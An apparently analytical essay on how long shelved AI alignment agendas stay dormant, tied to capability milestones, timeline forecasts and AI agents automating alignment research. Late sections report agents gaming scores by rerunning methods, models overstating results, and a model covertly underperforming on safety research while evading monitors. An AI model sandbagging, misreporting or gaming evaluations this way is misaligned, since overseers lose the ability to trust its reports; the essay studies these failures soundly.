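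| | Agent foundations | Impact measures | Quantilizers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | December 2014 | June 2016 | November 2015 |
| Last concentrated work | 2024, when MIRI's team left | October 2020 | May 2017, or 2019 if Carey's paper counts |
| Revival | no clear date | May 2026, provisional | none |
| Status | partly revived | partly revived | censored |
| Dormant interval | none established; two to three years so far if only MIRI's programme counts | 5 years 7 months | at least seven years, or 9 years 7 months from May 2017 |
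| Total lag | none established; 12 years and still open if only MIRI's programme counts | 9 years 11 months | at least 11 years 1 month |

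## The lags compared with each other and with AI capability milestones

Only three of the nine agendas clearly went dormant and came back: oracle and tool AI, corrigibility, and approval-directed agents. The table lists all nine by proposal date. For debate and assistance games, the figures in brackets apply only if a period with little work counts as a gap.

| Agenda | Proposal | Last work before the gap | Revival | Dormant interval | Total lag | Status |
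|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle and tool AI | May 2012 | Nov 2017 or Jan 2019 | Feb 2023 or Aug 2024 | 4y 1m to 6y 9m | 10y 9m to 12y 3m | revived |
| Corrigibility | Oct 2014 | Sept 2017 or Aug 2019 | 2023 or July 2024 | about 3½ to 7 years | just over 8 to just under 10 years | revived |
| Approval-directed agents | Dec 2014 | Nov 2020 | Jan 2025 | 4y 2m | 10y 1m | revived |
| Agent foundations | Dec 2014 | 2024, for MIRI's programme only | no clear date | none established | none established | partly revived |
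| Quantilizers | Nov 2015 | May 2017 or 2019 | none | at least 7 years | at least 11y 1m | censored |
| Impact measures | June 2016 | Oct 2020 | May 2026, provisional | 5y 7m | 9y 11m | partly revived |
| Assistance games | June 2016 | none (Apr 2020) | none (May 2024) | none (4y 1m) | none (7y 11m) | never dormant |
| Debate | May 2018 | none (2020) | none (Nov 2023) | none (just under 3 to just under 4 years) | none (5y 6m) | never dormant |
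| Amplification | Oct 2018 | Sept 2021 or Sept 2023 | none confirmed | at least 3y 3m | at least 8y 2m | censored |

Most of the dormant intervals fit a range of three to eight years, but the total lags fit it poorly. The intervals before all three confirmed revivals fall within that range, as does the one before the provisional revival of impact measures. The only doubtful case is approval-directed agents, whose interval grows to about ten years if decoupled approval doesn't count.

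None of the three agendas revived within eight years of being proposed. Total lags of three to eight years occur only under looser definitions. Debate and assistance games qualify if their periods of little work count as gaps, approval-directed agents qualify if decoupled approval counts as their revival, and amplification would qualify if the 2025 plan by Mai and colleagues leads to further work.

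### Dates of the capability milestones

In May 2020, OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model that could attempt many tasks after seeing a few examples. It released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Its first reasoning model, o1-preview, followed on 12 September 2024.

The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete is more informative about progress since then than the names of models. The evaluation nonprofit METR introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025). It is the length, in human working time, of the tasks that an agent completes half of the time.

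METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable timings, it relies on estimates. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

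where $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the horizon, and $\beta$ sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ were five hours and $\beta$ were 1 (invented figures), the agent would complete 83% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 20-hour tasks. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are and not how long the agent works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

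| Model | METR published its result | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

The two Claude figures come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, warns against taking the 12-hour figure literally. Its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the models could already do nearly all of the test's tasks. Even the larger task set that METR (2026) introduced in January had relatively few tasks the latest models could not do, and by May METR was calling any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

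METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update added much longer tasks, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. That agrees with the table, since at that rate the horizon would take about 11 months to double three times, from five hours to 40. However, most of the figures for how long the new tasks take humans are estimates. The models also did worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design evaluations for its own research, its staff found none of the results good enough to use.

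The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's latest figure is about 110 days. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human completion times, and the doubling times changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured five hours could be anywhere from about two hours to more than eleven. The reanalysis could not test whether METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time too.

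Increasing the time horizon by the same multiple can also be harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were nearly all equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. No particular horizon marks when an alignment agenda becomes testable, so the choice of milestone has to depend on what each agenda needs.

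### Response times

For each agenda, the table uses the first milestone that plausibly gave researchers a system on which to try out the agenda's main idea. The last column shows how much the result changes with another defensible milestone.

| Agenda | Milestone | Proposal to milestone | Response time | Response time from another milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, on the looser reading | GPT-4 | 4y 10m | 8 months | 3y 6m from GPT-3 |
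| Approval-directed agents | GPT-4 | 8y 3m | 1y 10m | 4 months from o1-preview |
| Corrigibility | ChatGPT | 8y 1m | 2 months to 1y 8m | 2y 8m to 4y 2m from GPT-3 |
| Oracle and tool AI | GPT-3 | 8 years | 2y 9m to 4y 3m | 3 months to 1y 9m from ChatGPT |
| Impact measures | o1-preview | 8y 3m | 1y 8m, provisional | 3y 2m from GPT-4 |
| Quantilizers | GPT-3 | 4y 6m | at least 6y 7m | at least 3y 9m from GPT-4 |
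| Amplification | GPT-3 | 1y 7m | at least 6y 7m | at least 3y 9m from GPT-4 |

GPT-4 is a better starting point than GPT-3 for measuring debate's lag. GPT-3 could already write something like an argument, which would make debate testable in 2020, but debate gave judges no advantage at first even with GPT-4, so an earlier model would probably have produced another null result.

For oracle AI, the choice of milestone depends on what "testable" means. GPT-3 only predicted text, which is close to what the agenda needed. ChatGPT added little to the technical case, but Bengio credits its release for his turn to safety research. Measuring from ChatGPT instead of GPT-3 shortens the response time by two and a half years.

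MONA is harder to match to a milestone. Two of its tests required a model that could write code or rewrite a loan application, which suggests something like GPT-4. If the agenda needed the kind of long training that made multi-step cheating a practical worry, o1-preview fits better. The Camera Dropbox test needs no language model, and someone could have programmed a small grid game like it in 2014. Judged by that test, approval-directed agents did not depend on any milestone, and the whole ten years was a delay in responding.

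ChatGPT is only an approximate milestone for corrigibility. It followed instructions, so people could in principle test whether such a system would accept being switched off, but the papers that revived the agenda were theoretical. For impact measures, o1-preview is a proxy for models that can do extended software work, the setting used in the 2026 experiment. Agent foundations has no row because no model release made the theory testable.

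Research on assistance games never went dormant, but it was still slow to build on an advance in AI capabilities. AssistanceZero appeared 7 years 4 months after AlphaZero, the program it extends. AlphaZero did not solve the whole problem, but much of the necessary technique had been public for years.

The revived agendas all resumed within about four years of the relevant capability milestone, and most within two. But becoming testable doesn't guarantee a revival. GPT-3 supplied the rough model of human behaviour that quantilizers had lacked, yet more than six years later nobody has resumed sustained work on them. Work on amplification even stopped after language models became available, when Ought wound down in September 2023, six months after GPT-4 came out.

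A response time of a year or two is short compared with a total lag of ten years, but long compared with the pace of recent AI progress. The provisional revival of impact measures came 20 months after o1-preview. At 135 days per doubling, the length of tasks AI can complete would have grown about 20-fold in that time, so researchers who set out to test one generation of models may end up publishing results on a very different one.

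### Did the ideas need ten years, or did language models arrive late?

If ideas needed some fixed time to mature, the total lags would all be about the same, and later proposals would have revived later. If instead something around 2023 revived old proposals regardless of their age, each extra year of age would add a year to the lag.

Three confirmed revivals are too few to tell these apart, so the calculation below adds debate and assistance games on their looser readings.

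| | Proposal | Latest defensible revival date | Total lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle and tool AI | May 2012 | August 2024 | 12y 3m |
| Corrigibility | October 2014 | July 2024 | 9y 9m |
| Approval-directed agents | December 2014 | January 2025 | 10y 1m |
| Assistance games | June 2016 | May 2024 | 7y 11m |
| Debate | May 2018 | November 2023 | 5y 6m |

The proposals span six years and the revivals only 14 months. In a straight-line fit to the five points, the lag falls by 1.1 years for each year later that an idea was proposed. With the earliest defensible revival dates, which spread the revivals over two years, it falls by 0.9 years. The lag would fall by exactly one year if all the ideas had been revived on the same date, and would not change if they all took the same time to mature. The total lags therefore mostly reflect how long before 2023 each idea was proposed.

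However, some of this pattern comes from how the agendas were chosen. They are on the list because interest in them returned, or might have returned, once capable language models existed. The list would leave out an idea from 2012 that faded and came back in 2017, as well as any revival in 2030. Bibliometrics has the same problem. Van Raan searched a database covering 1980 to 2013, so a search for papers that were rarely cited for ten years and then often cited for ten could find none published after 1994. Similarly, a proposal from 2018 can't yet have a lag of twelve years.

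One way to allow for this is to look only at the 79 months from GPT-3 to December 2026. If five revivals fell at random in that period, they would all be within two years of each other about 3% of the time. Adding the provisional revival of impact measures in May 2026 stretches the range to 40 months, and six random revivals would fall within a range that short about 12% of the time. So the clustering is probably real, but one more late revival would make it much weaker. The calculation also treats the revivals as independent, which they aren't.

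Even if the revivals do cluster, the cause may be the field's rapid growth rather than language models making the old ideas testable. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) finds that conference papers on large language models rose from almost none to about 1,296 in 2025, overtaking those on reinforcement learning during 2024. Suppose one safety paper in 500 takes up a given old agenda (an invented rate). With the 34 safety papers Silva counted for 2020, that agenda would get a new paper about every 15 years. With the 1,282 for 2025, it would get two or three a year, easily enough to count as a revival, even though nothing about the agenda had changed.

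Some agendas grew much more than others. The shares that Silva reports work out to a rise from 19 to about 417 papers on interpreting models, and from about 6 to about 770 on robustness, defences, capability control and threats. Output in agent foundations barely changed. Silva links the shift to the field's move towards large language models. A general increase in researchers cannot explain why one old agenda barely grew, so suitability for language models must have mattered as well.

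On the other hand, much of the work that restarted these agendas didn't use a language model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues returned to debate by proving theorems about it, Thornley and others did the same for corrigibility, and Bengio and colleagues' 2024 paper on a Bayesian oracle was also mathematical. These papers could have been written in 2018. Their timing fits better with researchers becoming convinced that powerful AI was close. Language models probably made some agendas testable and, at about the same time, led more people to think that all of them mattered.

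On either account, ten years is a poor guide to how long an agenda shelved in 2026 would stay shelved, because capable models and the sense of urgency already exist. Waiting for them made up most of the total lags. That wait would not happen again, although an agenda that depends on some future kind of AI could face a new one.

### Agendas that have not returned

The three confirmed revivals came after an average of 3 years 11 months of dormancy, using the dates that give the shortest defensible intervals. This average excludes agendas that have not yet been revived, some of which have been dormant for longer.

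Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. The standard remedy, the Kaplan–Meier curve, keeps each case in the calculation for as long as it was under observation. The share still dormant after time $t$ is

$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

where $d_i$ is the number of agendas that revive at time $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number still dormant and under observation just before. Here the clock starts at the last substantial work, using the shortest defensible interval for each agenda. Impact measures count as unrevived because the 2026 paper has had no follow-up.

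| Time since last work | Event | Still dormant just before | Share still dormant afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3y 3m | observation of amplification ends | 6 | 100% |
| 3y 5m | corrigibility revives | 5 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 4y 1m | oracle and tool AI revives | 4 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| 4y 2m | approval-directed agents revive | 3 | 60% × 2/3 = 40% |
| 6y 2m | observation of impact measures ends | 2 | 40% |
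| 7 years | observation of quantilizers ends | 1 | 40% |

Half of the agendas have revived by 4 years 2 months, so the typical interval barely changes. The average of the revivals implies that every agenda revives, but the curve levels off with 40% still dormant and gives no estimate of when they might revive, if ever. If someone follows up the 2026 paper on impact measures, the curve will drop to 20% at 5 years 7 months.

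Amplification doesn't affect these numbers, because it has been observed for less time than the shortest revival took. The same would be true of agent foundations, even if MIRI's programme were counted as a separate agenda. Recently shelved agendas provide almost no information about how long dormancy lasts.

With the longest defensible intervals, the share still dormant reaches 50% only after 6 years 10 months. Sampling error adds even more uncertainty than the choice of intervals. At 4 years 2 months, the estimate amounts to two out of five agendas still dormant, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 85%. The data rule out very little except that nearly all dormant agendas return quickly or that almost none do.

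The method also assumes that an agenda's chance of revival depends on how long it has been dormant. If the calendar year matters more, as the clustering suggests, the curve describes agendas shelved before ChatGPT and should not be used to predict the revival of those shelved afterwards.

### Why nine agendas may count for fewer

The nine agendas share many people, so their lags are not independent. Christiano proposed or helped to propose debate, amplification and approval-directed agents. Armstrong worked on oracles, corrigibility and low-impact AI. At MIRI, Soares and Fallenstein set out corrigibility and agent foundations within about two months of each other, and Taylor proposed quantilizers a year later. When MIRI changed its strategy, it took researchers away from several agendas at once, so some of the dormant periods probably have a common cause.

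The revivals also overlap. The 2025 review by Arb Research lists 12 outputs under a single heading on using AI to align AI, including five papers with "debate" in their titles, MONA, and the plan by Mai and colleagues.

The number of cases also depends on where one agenda ends and the next begins. Under the review's *Methodology* page, work can count as one agenda because of similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". Approval-directed agents and amplification could reasonably count as one agenda by that standard, since Christiano developed the second partly from the first. Ought's work would then have kept the merged agenda active until September 2023, only 16 months before MONA, and there would be two confirmed revivals instead of three.

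Selection by later fame probably biases these results the most. People remember a proposal from 2014 if somebody took it up again or if its author became well known. Proposals that faded completely are missing from the surveys and from the table above. Suppose there were five of these, all abandoned in 2018 and never resumed. Ten agendas instead of five would then be dormant just before the first revival, and the survival curve would level off at 70%. There would be no median because fewer than half would have returned within the period observed. A list of alignment proposals as they stood in, say, 2016 would show how many such cases there are, but nobody has compiled one.

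### The parts of a lag

The total lag is the wait for the milestone plus the response time after it. In the table of response times, the wait is about eight years for each of the three confirmed revivals, although choosing a different milestone can shift two or three years between the wait and the response. Response time includes the time before someone decides to resume the work and the time from that decision to the first new paper. Restart time overlaps with this second period and continues after the paper.

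The date of the decision is usually missing, but the other dates are easy to find. Papers date the proposal and the revival to the month, and model releases date the milestone to the day, once someone has settled which release matters.

Oracle AI is the exception, because journalists and LawZero itself have described how the organisation began.

| Stage | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the milestone | May 2012 | November 2022, ChatGPT | 10y 6m |
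| Time before the decision | November 2022 | spring 2024 | about a year and a half |
| Time to the first paper | spring 2024 | August 2024 | a few months |
| Time to a usable system | August 2024 | not reached by December 2026 | at least 2y 4m |

ChatGPT is the milestone here because it prompted Bengio's change of direction. If the February 2023 work on predictive models counts as the revival, then the revival predates LawZero's project, and the two middle rows describe a later restart. Either way, writing the first paper took the least time. Deciding to do the work took several times as long, and building something others can use has already taken longer than those two steps combined.

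The other agendas provide only partial evidence about this last part. New York University's experiment with human debaters took about a year from its pilots to publication. The training method for shutdownable agents took 21 months to go from small grids to language models. Neither span starts from a decision to revive an agenda. They suggest that going from a first result to one that applies to current models takes a year or two even with people already at work, but two examples are too few to establish a typical restart time.

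## How much time forecasts leave and how fast AI can restart research

Whether a year or two is soon enough to restart an agenda depends on when AI takes over AI research and how much of the revival AI systems can do themselves.

### What the forecasts date

Forecasters who seem to disagree by years are often dating different events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, separates the arrival of a given capability from the time when people drop out of AI research, and both from the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, uses three capability milestones:

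- With an Automated Coder, an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- With a superhuman AI researcher, the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI.
- Top-expert-dominating AI is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks.

The superhuman AI researcher is the most important milestone for a shelved agenda. Once a company has one, AI systems will do most of its alignment research too, so people need a way to supervise them by then.

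The group's forecasts moved much earlier in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) were only slightly shorter, and Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the three, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, all the forecasters thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%.

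The main reason was a study of Anthropic by METR, the group that measures task lengths. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which matches $2^{0.8} \approx 1.7$. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

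They then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that matched the 1.7 figure, gave a median of February 2027, or somewhat later if the effect had been only 1.2 in May. Several of these methods rely on evidence from a single company, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

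That evidence is also hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

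Another possible explanation is faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. METR ruled out such growth for training, but Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that it did not do so for experiments. In one model of AI progress, doubling the computing power for experiments relative to its trend makes progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. A company whose researchers become more productive also has good reason to let them run more experiments.

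Tadepalli also doubts the reports of how much AI helps. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported working up to 12 times as fast. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the newest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply researchers work only about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress is 10–12% faster. OpenAI's question makes it harder to exaggerate, but it measures only the gain over GPT-5.2.

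Company leaders have also given dates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that the company had built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028. In May, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028, according to Lermen (2026). In late 2025, Arb Research collected dates from company leaders for fully automated AI research, which ranged from mid-2027 to 2035.

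| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | probably during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | somewhat under 50% in 2027; surprising if nothing close by the end of 2028 |
| Paul Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | possible within 6–12 months |
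| OpenAI, September 2026 | automated AI researcher under human supervision | target of March 2028 |
| Jack Clark, May 2026 | AI research with no human involvement | 60% by the end of 2028 |

Christiano is now among those with the shortest timelines and has called for a pause. The end of 2028 is 25 months away. By comparison, work on what became LawZero began in spring 2024, more than two and a half years ago, and has not yet produced a system others can use.

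### How far past forecasts were off

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

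| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
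| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd made the two benchmark forecasts for LEAP, a forecasting panel, and was more bullish than most of its members. The panel and the survey of researchers are useful here mainly as a record of forecasting errors, because none of these questions were about when AI will automate AI research.

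Some forecasts of AI progress were roughly accurate, and at least one was too fast. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed a survey that had asked people to forecast benchmark scores for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The largest miss was an underestimate of 20 percentage points on a cybersecurity test. The *AI 2027* scenario predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July.

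This record doesn't justify moving every current forecast earlier. Todd attributes many of the misses to doubts that the faster progress since 2024 would last, and forecasters have since seen that it did. Most of the misses were about test scores and revenue, while forecasts of little effect on employment and economic output were accurate. Automating research falls somewhere between these two kinds of outcome.

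Company leaders' forecasts, by contrast, should be corrected toward later dates. In September 2026, OpenAI's target for an automated researcher was 18 months away. If it took up to three times as long, as happened with the six-month predictions, the researcher would arrive between March 2028 and March 2031. This range extrapolates a long way from a rule about short predictions, and OpenAI did reach its research-intern goal on time by its own measurements.

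Slower development would also leave more time. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Four to six such waits would add a year. Christiano wants a general pause, which could add more time, but Amodei opposes one.

### Agents working towards a score

Even if we can't gain much more time, AI might shorten the time it takes to restart research. The most encouraging evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), which gave AI agents ten known failures to reduce, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

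Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read a survey of earlier work, proposed a training method and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the result. The agents could see one another's scores and kept trying for up to 48 hours. On each benchmark $b$, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

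$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

The agents maximised the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks, so a poor result on any one benchmark sharply lowered the score. For example, a hypothetical method that closed 90%, 90% and 1% of the gap on three benchmarks would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of only 20%.

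The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on tests the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight researchers with experience of these failures had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for the researchers.

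The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. But people restarting an agenda could use agents the same way. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher, so trying 150 versions of an old idea is affordable if each test takes half an hour.

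However, the agents mostly followed the dominant literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods came from one published approach. Agents told only to fix a problem would therefore be unlikely to pick up a method that the field had dropped, and someone would have to point them to it. Even that may not help, because the agents did no better when they started from the researchers' ideas than when they chose their own direction. An old proposal may therefore save little time, at least on well-studied failures.

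*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, is closer to the dormant agendas. Its agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, which is much the same problem that amplification and debate address. Anthropic reports that after 800 hours of combined work over five days, the agents had closed 97% of the gap to a model trained on correct answers, at a cost of about $18,000. The speed is remarkable, but the researchers could measure that gap only because they had the correct answers, which people won't have when they supervise work beyond their own ability.

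Reviving an agenda also requires choosing good experiments. *TasteVal*, by Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026), tested this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments every time, so differences in programming skill didn't affect the result. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of the 24 recruited experts on each task, so it would need about 43 hours of processor time for an investigation that took the expert 100. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

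AI agents' engineering ability is still uneven. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs its models.

### Where success is harder to judge

Agents do much worse when they have to come up with new ideas or judge their own results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that people had already answered in work that was still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are a small sample, but the agents evidently didn't fail because of the programming.

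Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) asked models to invent a training method that matched a recent human-designed one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their scores are weak evidence that they can invent such methods.

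Epoch AI could measure the gain, so a clear score is evidently not enough when the task needs a new idea. This limitation is less serious for a dormant agenda, whose main idea has already been published. For instance, testing quantilizers on a language model is closer to what Chen and colleagues' agents did than to inventing a method.

Someone still has to decide which agendas deserve the effort, and models are poor at this. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026), tested whether models could pick the better of two safety research proposals, using 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would match at least 55 of the 92 labels (60%) about 4% of the time. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

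*TasteVal* uses an experiment to test whether the model chose well, while *TASTE* relies only on expert opinion, and nobody yet knows which proposals will work. Rapid improvement on *TasteVal* is therefore weak evidence of improvement on *TASTE*.

Relying on agents also risks results that only look successful. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could persuade people that a dangerous system is safe even if no agent is trying to deceive them. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method hoping for a lucky score. Their monitors could look for this because the rules were clear, but a flawed argument that people can supervise an AI system more capable than themselves may break no rule.

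In November, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities research. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. An earlier model had shown essentially no gap.

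This makes failure hard to interpret when a revival is delegated to AI agents. If agents spend a week on an old method and report that it doesn't work, the method may be bad or the agents may not have tried properly. In the second case, a sound agenda could be abandoned again, this time with a negative result on record. Some old agendas may be especially prone to this problem, since debate experiments require one model to argue for a false answer and shutdown tests put models in situations where they might resist. A sensible precaution is to have the agents first reproduce a known result from the same agenda, such as MONA's published figures, though agents that did this well could still hold back later.

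### Which agendas could restart in months

An agenda could plausibly restart in months if its main idea is already in print, its experiments are cheap, and its success can be measured numerically. For example, Heath's short training run left open whether a learned overseer works well enough for MONA. A team of AI agents could run the full training with dozens of overseers and count how often each trained agent cheated and how often it finished the task.

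The four agendas that have not clearly returned each have a part like this, along with a part that still depends on judgement.

| Agenda | What agents could test soon | What people would still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizers | hidden harm on tasks with a deliberately flawed goal, using a language model as the base distribution | which base distribution is safe enough |
| Impact measures | side effects in simulated worlds | which effects matter in the real world, and to whom |
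| Amplification | accuracy on questions with known answers | whether people can break down problems whose answers nobody can check |
| Agent foundations | proofs of precisely stated theorems | which definitions describe real agents |

Short experiments may also become scarcer. Chen and colleagues warn that more serious failures may appear only when an AI system works for days at a time, so each test would take far longer than half an hour. They did get a good result on one large model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, agents built on the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 brought its score on a broad behavioural audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. But this again depended on having an audit that could score the behaviour.

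The restart speed of agent foundations is the hardest to estimate, because the agenda lacks the right definitions as well as proofs. If it lacked only proofs, it might now be among the fastest to restart, since AI has solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics and software can check a formal proof without anyone having to trust the system that wrote it. But even if an AI system proved a hundred theorems about a definition of corrigibility in a week, which it might, people would still have to decide whether a machine that met the definition would let them switch it off.

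## What a shelved agenda is worth as insurance

AI agents may soon be able to restart some old agendas within months, but only if enough of each one survives and somebody tells them to work on it. Keeping an agenda ready to restart takes money and researchers' time. The model below is only an illustration of when this is worth doing, and its round numbers don't come from the nine agendas.

### The chance of finishing in time

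Let $T$ be the number of years until a revived agenda would come too late to help. Nobody knows $T$, so the model gives it a median, $m$, and assumes that the chance of having more than $x$ years left halves every $m$ years:

$$P(T > x) = 2^{-x/m}$$

The wait until the agenda is testable, $W$, and the restart time, $R$, both use up this time. The agenda finishes in time with probability $2^{-(W+R)/m}$.

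| Total delay, W + R | Median of 3 years | Median of 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 50% | 81% |
| 8 years | 16% | 57% |

These figures seem to show that people with short timelines should forget about shelved agendas, especially slow ones. But the value of insurance depends on how much difference it makes to keep the agenda recoverable. If upkeep cuts the restart time from $R_0$ to $R_1$, the chance of finishing in time rises by

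$$G = 2^{-W/m}\left(2^{-R_1/m} - 2^{-R_0/m}\right)$$

Suppose upkeep cuts the restart time from three years to one.

| | Median of 3 years | Median of 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Testable now (W = 0) | 79% − 50% = 29 points | 93% − 81% = 12 points |
| Testable in 8 years (W = 8) | 12.5% − 7.9% = about 5 points | 53.6% − 46.7% = about 7 points |

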